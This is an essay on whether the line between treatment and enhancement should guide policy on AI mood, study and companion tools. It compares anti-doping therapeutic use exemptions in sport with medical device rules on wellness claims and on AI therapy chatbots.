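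Much of the benefit of being tall comes from being taller than other people, so if every child grew four inches taller, most of the advantage would vanish. Economists call goods like height, whose value depends on how much other people have, positional goods, and the objection applies only to them. University places and exam rankings are also positional, which is why the study assistant in Case B could harm other students. A good night's sleep isn't positional, and neither is the comfort the chatbot gives in Case A, since nobody else feels worse because that user feels better. The objection therefore doesn't apply to many enhancements of mood.

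The argument from competition also applies to some treatments. If medication helps a student with ADHD overtake a classmate in a competitive exam, the classmate loses a place just as they would to a healthy student on stimulants. People accept the first result and not the second because they think the student with ADHD has a claim to help. This reason comes from the argument from need, and the argument from competition adds no further support.

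Social pressure can also arise with both enhancement and treatment. Sandel reports that players on some professional teams criticised colleagues for "playing naked" when they took the field without amphetamines. Gurcan imagines a neural implant that greatly improves thinking but costs too much for many people, or puts those who refuse it at a disadvantage that nobody can reasonably make up for. Either would be a strong reason to restrict the implant. But an employer could also press a worker with diagnosed anxiety to use a therapy app, and the diagnosis would make the pressure worse.

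A defender of the line can reply that it roughly separates what reduces inequality from what increases it, because treatment usually goes to people who are behind and enhancement to people who are already ahead. This is often true of expensive technology. It is less true of a free study assistant, which may help weak students most, and it is false of costly treatments that only the rich can buy. Unfairness can also be remedied without considering health. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that the International Olympic Committee dealt with the advantage of a new swimsuit at the Sydney Games by providing it to every team.

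### Risk

The fourth and most practical argument is that ill people start from a worse position, so they have more to gain from an intervention and less to lose if it goes wrong. It is therefore permissible for doctors to expose them to risks that would be unacceptable for healthy people. Erler and Müller call a version of this argument "the Assumption" and examine it in the context of research on soldiers.

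The claim that treatment justifies more risk than enhancement is false in general, because an enhancement can bring benefits large enough to justify more risk than a cream for a mild rash would. Erler and Müller therefore limit the claim to interventions with benefits of similar size. If artificial legs became better than natural ones, an amputee and a healthy volunteer could both end up running equally fast. But the volunteer would have to give up two working legs, so the amputee would clearly get the better trade-off.

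Even the revised claim has exceptions. Erler and Müller describe a person with excessive sleepiness who needs 200 milligrams of modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, to become as alert as a healthy person on 100 milligrams. The higher dose may carry more risk, which could cancel out the advantage of starting from a lower level. If a device has almost no risk, as some non-invasive ones might, the comparison between patients and healthy users hardly matters.

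The argument also doesn't produce a boundary. On a well-being scale from 0 to 100, a brain implant might either work, taking its user to 80, or fail disastrously, taking them to 0. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the user's average outcome is 80 × (1 − *p*). The implant is worth having, on average, for anyone who starts below that number.

| User's starting level | 1% risk of disaster | 10% risk | 40% risk |
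|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (severely depressed) | +59.2 | +52 | +28 |
| 50 (mildly depressed) | +29.2 | +22 | −2 |
| 75 (healthy) | +4.2 | −3 | −27 |

The break-even point is 79.2 when the risk is 1 per cent, 72 when it is 10 per cent and 48 when it is 40 per cent. If doctors diagnose depression in anyone below 60, a rule that gave the implant only to people with a diagnosis would be too strict at a 1 per cent risk, because the healthy user would still benefit, and too lax at 40 per cent, because the mildly depressed patient would be worse off. A more cautious rule that gave extra weight to disasters would lower every break-even point, but each would still depend on the risk.

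Defenders of the line can say that officials need something simpler than this, and that a diagnosis is a decent guide to how much someone would benefit. That is probably true for surgery, but a diagnosis is less useful for software that people can stop using at any time, unless the software has lasting effects. In a 2022 survey that Gurcan cites, 59 per cent of Americans said that brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, so the public seems to care about reversibility as well as health.

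### Judging by well-being instead

If the moral difference depends mostly on need, harm and risk, it may be simpler to ask about them directly. This is roughly the idea behind the welfarist account, which counts any change in a person's biology or psychology as an enhancement if it raises their chances of leading a good life in their circumstances. In *Enhancing Gender*, Zohny, Earp and Savulescu (2022) explain why the account gives up the line between treatment and enhancement. People value normal functioning for what it lets them do, so a treatment is worth having only insofar as it makes life go better. The same is true of improvements beyond the norm, and even of some reductions in function. A vasectomy, for example, stops a healthy organ from functioning normally but can still be a good choice.

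Zohny and colleagues apply this to transgender people who want hormones or surgery. Health systems generally require a diagnosis first, but many transgender people reject the idea that they have a disorder, and some are not distressed at all. A welfarist doctor would ask whether the change was likely to improve the person's life. In Case A, the same question would apply to both chatbot users, and the depressed user would usually have a stronger claim only because they have more to gain.

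People disagree, however, about what a good life is. Gurcan argues that someone may reasonably prefer to stay as they were born, and concludes that enhancement can be permissible but is not the duty Savulescu has claimed it is. Hofmann objects that the idea of enhancement is vague, so giving up the line does not by itself produce a clear limit. Disagreement is also wider than the Western debate suggests. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, introduce a Confucian account that welcomes improvements in intellect and emotional connection because they help people to cultivate virtue. The same account rejects changes that would alter what it is to be human, such as giving people wings.

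Kahane and Savulescu reply that only a radical relativist or nihilist could think that no values are firm enough to guide enhancement. On almost every moral view, for example, extreme selfishness is bad. This answers the sceptic, but agreeing that extreme selfishness is bad doesn't help a regulator decide whether a companion program has improved the life of the user in Case D, who used to want to play the cello. It is better to ask whether a change improves someone's life, as welfarists do, than whether it counts as treatment or enhancement, but two competent assessors may well disagree about the answer.

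### Variation within the normal range

Kahane and Savulescu also challenge the idea that normal functioning is a good place to stop. Their main example is an experiment with citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effects of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. People who took it became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan concluded that serotonin makes moral judgement worse. Kahane and Savulescu answer that, if so, this is a reason to lower people's serotonin rather than leave it alone.

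Kahane and Savulescu's general argument begins with the claim that enhancements of mood or thinking mostly adjust processes that already exist in the brain. Evolution, diet and chance set the present levels of those processes, and none of them is directed at what people value, so the present level is unlikely to be the best one. Levels also vary a great deal between healthy people, so even if one level were ideal, most people wouldn't have it. Kahane and Savulescu conclude that there is some reason to adjust the level, up or down, by any morally acceptable means.

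What is normal may not be good enough, which matters for the line between treatment and enhancement. Someone who has never been ill could move from the gloomier end of the healthy range to the more cheerful end, and this might transform their life even if they end up no more cheerful than many people already are. Kahane and Savulescu note that giving most people an IQ of 140 would also be a dramatic change, although plenty of people already have one.

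Harris doubted that any drug could weaken people's bad aversions without also weakening the good ones. Kahane and Savulescu respond that the present levels of these aversions also have mixed effects, so side effects alone don't favour keeping them. They are right, but people still have to work out which changes would help. Even if a clock is almost certainly a few minutes wrong, moving its hands at random usually won't make it more accurate. The argument gives people reason to look for improvements, but to make a change only when they have good evidence about which direction is better.

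### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias, the mistake of preferring the present level of a trait merely because it is the present level. As Kahane and Savulescu describe it, anyone who thinks that more of a trait would be bad should ask whether less of it would be good. For example, if both a longer and a shorter attention span would make life worse, then attention span must already be at its best level. That could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and anyone who believes it should be able to explain it.

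Some explanations pass the test. For example, evolution has probably made the human heart a good size, and making it larger or smaller may carry risks or drawbacks that outweigh the gain.

A deeper objection is that people can want to keep something without thinking it is the best available. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a conservatism on which people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when something slightly better could replace them. The reviewer at Crooked Timber shares this outlook. Parents don't want to exchange their son for a slightly kinder boy, and this isn't because they misjudge how kind he is. Someone might feel the same way about their own temperament and refuse to change it in either direction without being biased.

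This limits what the reversal test can prove, but it doesn't show that the line between treatment and enhancement marks a moral difference. Cohen's kind of conservatism protects the traits that people value having, whether or not those traits are healthy. A person can be attached to a melancholy that a psychiatrist would diagnose, or be sick of a shyness that no psychiatrist would.

### The jobs that remain

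None of these arguments shows that the line can settle what people may do, and the most careful recent defence doesn't claim that it can. Gurcan argues that treatments are generally permissible because existing institutions already control most of the problems they cause, while enhancements are permissible only when someone has dealt with the problems they raise. This fits Daniels's idea of a warning flag. A critic could object that the flag achieves little because officials must still examine every case. Gurcan replies that officials can use it to see where to be vigilant and where to worry mainly about access.

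This is plausible for drugs and surgery, which come with trials, prescribers and follow-up appointments. It is much less plausible for AI. A depressed person who talks to a general chatbot has none of these safeguards, even though the chatbot may be treating them. If the flag marks missing safeguards, it applies to both users in Case A.

The line is more useful for deciding what insurers should pay for than for deciding which products need testing. The argument from need supports giving priority to the sick when money is short. The exceptions Erler describes are reasons to cover particular enhancements too, not to abandon the line. For testing, the argument from risk supports checks that tighten gradually as the danger rises and as the user has less to gain, so a single line is less useful.

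The line between treatment and enhancement is most useful for deciding who should be exempt from a ban, since the ban has its own justification and a diagnosis is reasonable evidence of a need strong enough to warrant an exemption. But people learn what the examiner wants to hear. Zohny and colleagues cite some evidence that requiring a diagnosis encourages transgender patients to rehearse whichever account of their distress will get them treatment soonest.

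## How sport applies the line

Sports officials have decided for more than thirty years which athletes may take drugs that their rivals may not. During the 1980s, the International Olympic Committee banned several classes of commonly prescribed drugs, so some sick athletes had to choose between their medicine and their sport. Its medical commission agreed to exemptions from the 1992 Barcelona Games onwards. But the commission feared that athletes would abuse the exemptions, so it gave them little publicity and kept them out of the Olympic medical code for another eight years, according to *Therapeutic use exemptions (TUEs) at the Olympic Games 1992-2012* (2013).

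The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), whose code binds most international sports, has had a formal standard for these therapeutic use exemptions since 2005. The standard uses the line between treatment and enhancement only to excuse patients from a general ban. WADA approved the latest edition, the *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2025), on 5 December 2025, but the 2023 edition applies until the new one takes effect on 1 January 2027.

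### From application to decision

An athlete normally has to apply before taking or even possessing the drug. National competitors apply to their country's anti-doping organisation, and international ones to their sport's federation. The application must include a diagnosis and the evidence for it. For the 2026 Winter Olympics, the International Testing Agency's *Therapeutic Use Exemption (TUE) Application Form* (2026) required a full medical history and the results of all relevant examinations, laboratory tests and scans. If a permitted drug could treat the condition, the athlete also had to justify using a prohibited one.

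A panel then assesses the application. It should include at least three doctors with experience of treating athletes, and every member must sign a conflict-of-interest declaration. The athlete has to show that they meet each condition "on the balance of probabilities" (more likely than not). The panel tries to reach a consensus but can decide by majority, and it usually decides within 21 days. If it approves the application, it specifies the dose, how the athlete may take the drug and when the permission expires. The new edition limits permissions to ten years. If the panel refuses, it must explain why, and the athlete can seek a review or appeal.

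Some athletes can apply for an exemption afterwards, for example if they needed emergency treatment. The rule is detailed but still leaves room for judgement, because WADA can agree to an exemption for an athlete who doesn't meet the usual conditions if refusing would be "manifestly unfair".

The panel does not consider whether the drug is the safest or most suitable treatment. That remains a matter for the athlete's own doctor.

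### The four conditions

Under Article 4.2 of the new edition, an athlete must meet four conditions:

1. They have a diagnosed medical condition, supported by clinical evidence.
2. The prohibited drug or method is an indicated treatment for that condition, and there is no reasonable permitted alternative.
3. The treatment will probably not improve their performance beyond what a return to their normal state of health would.
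4. Their need for it does not result, even partly, from earlier use of a prohibited substance without an exemption.

Article 4.2 is stricter than a rule that only separated treatment from enhancement. A panel can refuse an exemption to a plainly ill athlete if a permitted drug would work or if past doping caused the illness.

The 2023 edition requires that there be no permitted alternative, but WADA left this requirement out of the first draft of the new edition. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process* explained that the organisations WADA consulted had found the requirement problematic and that removing it would better reflect medical practice. It gave the example of high blood pressure, which doctors may treat with a combined pill that contains a diuretic, a type of drug that WADA prohibits. After strong objections, WADA restored the requirement in the second draft. It conceded that, according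 to most anti-doping organisations, doctors don't usually consider permitted alternatives, but thought the idea could still help panels in some cases.

The final wording therefore changes little. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* treats the condition about alternatives as the old condition moved to a new place. Under a revised comment, panels should consider evidence-based guidelines, side effects and access to medicines, and athletes still don't always have to try a permitted drug without success before using a prohibited one. The condition is useful because it limits how many athletes use prohibited drugs, and so how often a panel has to estimate what an athlete's normal health would be.

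### Health "but for" the condition

Article 4.2(c), the requirement about normal health, comes closest to stating the line between treatment and enhancement. WADA defines an athlete's normal state of health as their health "but for the medical condition" they want to treat. The panel therefore has to compare the treated athlete with an imagined version of the same person without the condition, rather than with the species norm, a population cut-off or the athlete's own earlier state.

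Suppose a runner would finish 10,000 metres in 29 minutes, but an illness slows them to 29 minutes 40 seconds. A drug that brought them back to 29 minutes would meet the condition, but one that brought them to 28 minutes 50 seconds would not. A healthy rival whose best time is 29 minutes 20 seconds can't take either drug, even though the treated runner will beat them. The rule lets athletes regain the performance they lost to illness, but it doesn't make the contest more equal.

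This individual baseline suits people with lifelong conditions as well as elite athletes. The student with ADHD in Case B received an enhancement if the baseline is the student's own past. Under WADA's definition, the baseline is how well the student would concentrate without ADHD, so help up to that level counts as treatment.

Nobody can observe this imagined person. If an athlete fell ill at 25, their earlier results give the panel some idea of what they could do in good health. An athlete born with the condition has no such results. A panel can check the dose and sometimes the level of a hormone in the blood, but neither shows how fast the athlete would have run without the condition.

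The baseline also depends on which facts about an athlete count as a medical condition. Sprinters slow as they age. If age were a medical condition, an ageing sprinter's normal state of health would be that of a younger person, and many more drugs would count as treatment. WADA therefore still needs a separate account of disease, which it has to provide in its guidance on testosterone.

### Testosterone, illness and age

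Testosterone helps build muscle, and WADA prohibits athletes from taking it. Some men produce too little of it, a condition called hypogonadism. WADA's guidance, which World Masters Athletics' *Testosterone Replacement or Supplementation* reproduces for older competitors, divides the causes into organic and functional. Organic causes are defects in, or damage to, the testicles or the parts of the brain that control them, such as a genetic abnormality, a pituitary tumour or the effects of chemotherapy. Functional causes include obesity, severe stress, overtraining, alcohol, opioids and ageing. Under the guidance, panels should grant exemptions only for organic causes.

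A low testosterone reading is therefore not enough. New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission tells applicants to have their testosterone and related hormones measured at least twice, and also requires a diagnosis that identifies the cause. According to the *Androgen Deficiency Male Hypogonadism Testosterone Checklist* from USADA, the US anti-doping agency, athletes who already take testosterone must follow WADA's rules on stopping it before they give samples, because the tests would otherwise partly measure the drug.

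If two 60-year-old sprinters have the same low testosterone and the same tiredness, but one had his testicles damaged by chemotherapy and the other has simply aged, only the first can get an exemption. World Masters Athletics accepts that the second man may need testosterone to relieve his symptoms, but he can't compete if he takes it.

The two sprinters resemble Johnny and Billy, the boys who were equally short for different reasons. In both pairs, the cause matters more than the measurement. But WADA has drawn a line that suits sport and is narrower than the one between health and disease. Its list of functional causes includes kidney failure, cancer and HIV infection, and a man whose testosterone has fallen because of HIV is ill by any definition.

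World Masters Athletics gives two reasons for being strict. One is that taking testosterone can raise haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. This can give an older man a substantial advantage even if his testosterone stays within the normal range. But the same effect could help the man who had chemotherapy, so this reason doesn't explain why only he qualifies.

The better reason is that many older men compete with low testosterone and no symptoms, and anyone who raised theirs would have an advantage over them. Everyone in an age group is ageing, and part of the contest is how well they run despite it. This justifies refusing the drug to a man who wants to race, but not to one who only wants to feel less tired.

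### ADHD without a blood test

Doctors diagnose ADHD from a person's history and behaviour because no laboratory test can confirm it. Sports bodies compensate by requiring more assessments. World Athletics' *Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* calls for two independent assessment reports based on standard diagnostic criteria. The symptoms must occur regularly and in more than one setting. Major League Baseball runs its own drug programme with the players' union, the MLBPA, which says an expert panel on ADHD can also request neuropsychological testing.

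Sport uses two different tests of disease. For an athlete to use testosterone, a doctor must find a particular kind of physical cause, such as damaged testicles, and symptoms alone don't count. For ADHD, a recognised pattern of symptoms is enough. If panels demanded a physical cause for ADHD, almost nobody would qualify, because doctors can't identify one in an individual patient. Low mood and poor concentration are more like ADHD than like damaged testicles, so a rule for AI that changes mood or thinking would probably have to rely on the weaker, symptom-based test.

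Requiring two independent reports makes it harder for an athlete to rely on one sympathetic doctor, but the athlete can still describe the same rehearsed symptoms twice. The condition about normal health is also still almost impossible to check, because nobody knows how alert a particular shortstop would be without ADHD. A stimulant could take the player slightly past that point without anyone noticing.

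### How well the system works

*Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games* (Vernec and Healy, 2020) compared athletes' exemptions with their results at the five Games from 2010 to 2018. Fewer than 1 per cent of athletes competed with a valid exemption, according to the German Sport University Cologne's summary, and having one had no meaningful association with winning a medal. Vernec and Healy both worked for WADA, which has an interest in showing that its system is fair.

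The result makes widespread, effective abuse less likely, but it doesn't rule out a modest advantage. If 200 athletes with exemptions each had a one in ten chance of a medal, they would win 20 medals on average, but luck alone would often move the total by four or more. If the exemptions raised each athlete's chance by a quarter, the average would rise to 25, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from luck. An advantage could also be hidden if illness would otherwise have caused athletes with exemptions to win fewer medals than their rivals.

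Baseball is more troubling. In 2013, the league granted 119 exemptions for attention deficit disorder and three for hypogonadism, according to Anderson, then its programme administrator, in *Independent program administrator issues annual report*. That year, seven of the eight positive tests that led to discipline were for Adderall, a common ADHD drug. ADHD exemptions fell to 61 in 2024 and a record low of 54 in 2025, according to AP's *Exemptions for ADHD drugs in MLB drop to record-low 54* (2025). They still made up nearly all of the 57 exemptions granted for 2025 (Martin, 2025, *2025 Public Report from the Joint MLB-MLBPA Independent Program Administrator*).

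The league's 30 teams can each have 40 players on their full rosters, or 1,200 in total. On that basis, about 10 per cent of players had an ADHD exemption in 2013 and 4.5 per cent had one in 2025. Players need exemptions only if they want medication, so it is fairer to compare them with adults who take stimulants than with all adults who have a diagnosis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 6 per cent of American adults had a current ADHD diagnosis in 2023. About a third of those adults took stimulants, or roughly 2 per cent of all adults. The 2025 rate in baseball was about twice that.

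This doesn't prove abuse, because players are younger than the average adult and diagnoses are more common among younger adults. Players also have team doctors and good insurance, and more than 1,200 of them may be on a roster at some point in a season. The fall in approvals since 2013 is just as hard to interpret, because stricter panels, fewer diagnoses or fewer applications could each have caused it.

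Critics also complain that a valid exemption can still give an athlete an advantage. Cycling Weekly's *TUEs don’t help you win an Olympic medal, according to anti-doping study* noted that exemptions had become a major talking point in cycling. In 2016, hackers published records showing that Bradley Wiggins, who won the 2012 Tour de France, had permission to use a strong anti-inflammatory drug for asthma and allergies before major races. The drug can also help a rider lose weight. Wiggins denied seeking an advantage and the exemptions were valid, but the case showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a drug has only restored someone's health.

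The same conditions can also be stricter or looser depending on who applies them. USADA's *Premier Sports TUE Policy* (2026), written for a separate programme, has nearly the same four conditions as WADA's standard. But under USADA's policy, a panel can be a single doctor, and an athlete who would have qualified in advance automatically gets an exemption afterwards. This helps sick athletes who forgot to apply, but it gives athletes less reason to apply beforehand.

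The Enhanced Games, which its organisers scheduled for Las Vegas in May 2026, drop the line between treatment and enhancement. Healthy competitors may use performance-enhancing drugs that WADA prohibits, under medical supervision. Nobody needs an exemption because there is no general ban. Doctors judge whether an athlete can take a drug safely, not whether they need it. Supervision doesn't remove the pressure on reluctant athletes to keep up, though supporters can argue that adults should be free to take this risk.

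### What the rule depends on

WADA's rule works tolerably well because it is part of a larger system. Athletes can check a list of prohibited substances and methods, which WADA updates every year and all signatories to its code must follow (WADA, 2025). The list is partly open-ended, since WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code International Standard Prohibited List 2023* (2023) has a general class for "non-approved substances", which covers drugs that no health authority has approved for human use. Even so, it is much more definite than a ban on "enhancement" would be.

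Athletes must also apply for permission before they take a banned drug, and independent doctors judge their applications. Testing gives them a reason to comply. For example, baseball carried out 11,700 tests in the year to the end of the 2025 World Series, and two led to discipline. Finally, athletes accept the rules in order to compete against each other. That competition is why the drugs are banned, and it gives rivals a reason to want the ban enforced.

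Few of these features exist in the four AI cases:

| Feature | A: mood chatbot | B: study assistant | C: brain implant | D: companion program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of what is prohibited | No | Sometimes, in exam rules | No | No |
| Approval before use | No | Sometimes, for disability support in exams | Yes, before surgery | No |
| Medical panel | No | Rarely, though schools may ask for a specialist's report | A clinical team, but not usually an independent panel | No |
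| Testing | No | In the exam room, but not at home | Possible, through the device's settings | No |
| Shared contest | No | Yes | No | No |

The implant in Case C would be the easiest to monitor. A clinic could record how much stimulation the patient received and limit any increase, so it would have more control over the dose than any sports official. It could also use WADA's baseline and try to raise the patient's mood only to where it would be without depression. But if the patient has been depressed since childhood, nobody knows where that is, and the clinic would have no better idea than a sports official of where to stop.

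Reviewing each user would be hard in Case A because there are so many. Twenty-two per cent of American adults, or nearly 60 million people, have used chatbots for mental health advice. If three doctors each spent ten minutes on every user, the reviews would take almost 30 million hours, or a year's work for about 16,000 full-time doctors. Relying on self-reported diagnoses would take much less work, but anyone could claim to have one. Even a perfect panel would have no obvious reason to turn away the healthy user, who isn't competing with anyone.

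The user of the companion program in Case D has no illness on which to base an application. A company could keep complete records of the user's conversations with the program, which would provide plenty of evidence. But an examiner would first need to know which changes in a person's wishes to look for, and WADA's list is no model for that.

Case B is the closest to sport, because both students sit the same exam. Schools already grant something like therapeutic use exemptions, such as extra time for students with a documented disability. They could ban AI assistants from the exam room and let the student with ADHD keep the reminders. A ban on using the assistant at home would be harder to justify. Sport prohibits some drugs during training because their effects can last until the race. What a student learns from the assistant also lasts until the exam, but the exam is supposed to reward learning.

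## How medical device law applies the line

Unlike anti-doping panels, which examine the athlete, device regulators rarely meet the people who will use a product. They therefore apply the line between treatment and enhancement to the product, usually before it goes on sale. They mainly look at its intended purpose, which is what the maker says it is for. This avoids arguments about baselines, because a stated purpose is easier to assess than a person's mood, but it also gives companies a good deal of control over which rules apply to them.

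### Intended purpose in Europe and the United States

Article 2(1) of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), defines a medical device as an article, including software, that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. *Definition of medical devices*, a page from the Finnish regulator Fimea, lists these purposes, which include diagnosing, preventing, treating or alleviating disease, and compensating for an injury or disability. They also include modifying a "physiological" state, which could describe many enhancements, but the regulation counts this only as one of several "specific medical purposes".

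Regulators find the intended purpose in the maker's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Recital 19 of the regulation adds that software is not a medical device if its maker intends it for lifestyle and well-being. General-purpose software is not a medical device either, even when a hospital uses it.

The American definition is wider. According to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a device is a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect "the structure or any function of the body". The second part doesn't mention disease, so a headset that sharpened a healthy person's memory could be a device. But in 2016 Congress excluded from the definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. American law therefore applies something like the treatment-enhancement line to software but not to hardware.

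Wellness products are sold for general well-being and not for a disease. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's note, wellness software is outside the definition of a device, while the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on other wellness products. The agency could reverse that choice, but only Congress could change the exclusion for software.

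### What a wellness product may promise

The FDA revised its wellness policy on 6 January 2026. The policy covers products that make only wellness claims and pose a low risk to safety. Its examples show how much depends on the wording of the claim:

| What the maker says the software does | How the FDA classes the claim |
|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or helps manage stress | Wellness |
| Improves concentration or learning capacity | Wellness |
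| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help with "living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle | Wellness |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Medical |
| Diagnoses or treats autism | Medical |

The maker of the study assistant in Case B could therefore promise both students better concentration without the software becoming a medical device. If the maker promised that it treats ADHD, the same software would need FDA review.

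The third and fourth rows both mention anxiety. A maker may refer to a chronic disease in a wellness claim if it says that healthy choices "may help" someone live well with the disease or reduce their risk of it, and if experts generally accept that link. The link is between the disease and a healthy lifestyle, so the maker doesn't have to show that the app makes anyone sleep longer or exercise more. The FDA warns that meeting the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

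Covington says the revision contains ambiguities that may be hard to apply. A new passage in a discussion of wearable sensors may be one example. It excludes products whose advertising or interface refers to specific diseases, but the same document still allows software makers to mention anxiety, migraine and diabetes.

A company can't always escape regulation with a disclaimer, because the FDA expects a product's advertising and interface to match its stated use. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, discusses ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI said the product was not a diagnostic tool, but promised that it would draw on users' uploaded health records and help them understand their test results. The Petrie-Flom Center argues that a maker's claims about intended use are not enough to avoid FDA regulation. This argument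 is persuasive when a product's features contradict its disclaimer, but less helpful for a general chatbot whose maker says nothing about health and whose users bring up their depression themselves.

The policy's other condition, low risk, rules out anything implanted or invasive, as well as technology that may endanger users unless regulators impose specific controls. The FDA's examples include a brain stimulator marketed as improving memory. In principle, this condition could exclude from the policy a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to suicidal users. However, Congress's exclusion for software depends only on intended use, not on risk.

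### Case A under both sets of rules

Suppose a company builds the chatbot in Case A and drafts two advertisements, one describing the chatbot as a treatment for depression and the other as a way to unwind after a hard day.

The first advertisement makes the chatbot a medical device in the EU and the United States. In the EU, the company must carry out a clinical evaluation, which assesses the evidence that the product is safe and works. Unless the product is in the lowest risk class, an independent inspection body must also approve it. In the United States, the FDA would normally review it before sale. Existing rules for comparable software without AI require well-controlled clinical trials and checks on the software and its hazards.

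A recent American example is Motivista, a prescription app for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* that phase 3 trial results supported its clearance. The app is for adults who are also under a clinician's care.

With the second advertisement, the chatbot is a wellness product, so the company needs no trial under device law in either place. Other laws still apply, including consumer law and the AI laws.

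Device law classifies a product by how it is advertised, so unlike the anti-doping rules, it doesn't separate the two users. The depressed user who picks the wellness version may rely on an untested treatment, while the healthy user who manages to get the medical version benefits from trials designed for someone else.

Companies' claims matter because someone who believes that an app treats depression may use it instead of seeing a doctor. A false claim can therefore cause harm even if the conversations are harmless. Two competent assessors can also usually agree on whether an advertisement mentions treatment. But the rule fails another part of the test for a usable line, because a company can move its product across the line by rewording the advertisement. It also does little for the many people who get mental health advice from general chatbots that aren't advertised for that purpose.

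### The FDA's meeting on AI therapists

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about mental health devices that use generative AI, which composes its own replies. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. This left out the general chatbots that many people already use for support.

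The committee mainly discussed an imaginary patient with diagnosed major depression who was sometimes tearful because of growing stress and refused to see a therapist. A doctor would prescribe a chatbot that provided therapy at home. The committee thought this could widen access to care, but worried that the chatbot might miss signs of self-harm or give unsafe advice, and that patients might become dependent on it.

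The committee wanted better evidence than a comparison with people on a waiting list. Members asked for trials that measured both patients' daily functioning and their scores on a depression questionnaire. They also wanted to know how often the software missed a patient in danger, and suggested testing it under a clinician's supervision first.

The FDA then described three ways that the maker might expand its market, which the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) sets out:

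1. Sell the chatbot without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression.
2. Let it diagnose and treat depression in people who have symptoms but have not seen a clinician.
3. Let it diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness, in people who may have no diagnosis but have been feeling sad.

The committee considered all three versions riskier than the prescription one, and the third the riskiest. Yet the third version's customers would include people like the healthy user in Case A. A company would need exceptionally strong evidence to diagnose and treat that user's sadness, but it could avoid FDA review by offering help with stress instead.

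This makes some sense because the third version makes diagnoses. If it wrongly told someone that they were only sad, they might not seek treatment for a serious illness. But a wellness chatbot can also miss one. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the meeting that the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices was flawed. The categories overlap, she argued, and a vulnerable user may quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. A product's label can therefore become wrong within days because the user's condition has changed, even if its software and advertising have not.

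Thomas Hull, a psychologist who spoke about the company Slingshot AI, defended the wellness category. Slingshot sells Ash, an app that supports people with stress and relationship problems. Hull argued that existing FDA policy dealt with the main risks of such tools and that heavy new rules were unnecessary. When a committee member asked how Slingshot separated wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices that the app cannot diagnose users and that they must combine it with professional care.

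Notices may help some users, but they are weak evidence that ill people use the app only for wellness. Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders could not overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators might have to limit what the systems do.

Other speakers raised a problem close to Case D. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients who wanted more contact with people but formed one-sided relationships with AI tools that worked against that goal. Sneha Dave, who directs the patient group Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Under the present rules, a program is unlikely to count as a medical device if its maker promises only companionship, because that is not a medical claim.

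### Decisions since the meeting

The committee asked for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness. The wellness policy that the FDA issued two months later doesn't mention AI. The agency has also planned guidance on the evidence that digital mental health treatments need. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker from the app maker Veisund, Moen (2026) reports that this guidance is on a list of documents "under construction", with no publication date.

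In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA says the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. Patients, care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

The FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. It also reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Many young people were therefore getting advice from products that the FDA had not authorised for that use.

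However, the FDA has let some AI therapy reach patients without the usual authorisation. Its TEMPO pilot covers digital devices that care providers use within a new Medicare payment scheme. In August 2026, the agency added two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, according to MedTech Dive. Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour. Patients with depression or anxiety have 20-minute phone sessions with an AI voice agent. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

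Unpacked claims to treat illness, so under the ordinary rules it would need FDA authorisation before sale. The agency instead requires companies in the pilot to collect and report data on how patients fare. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot, although Limbic did submit more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, to join. The pilot partly replaces testing before sale with supervision and later data, neither of which protects a depressed person who uses a wellness chatbot alone.

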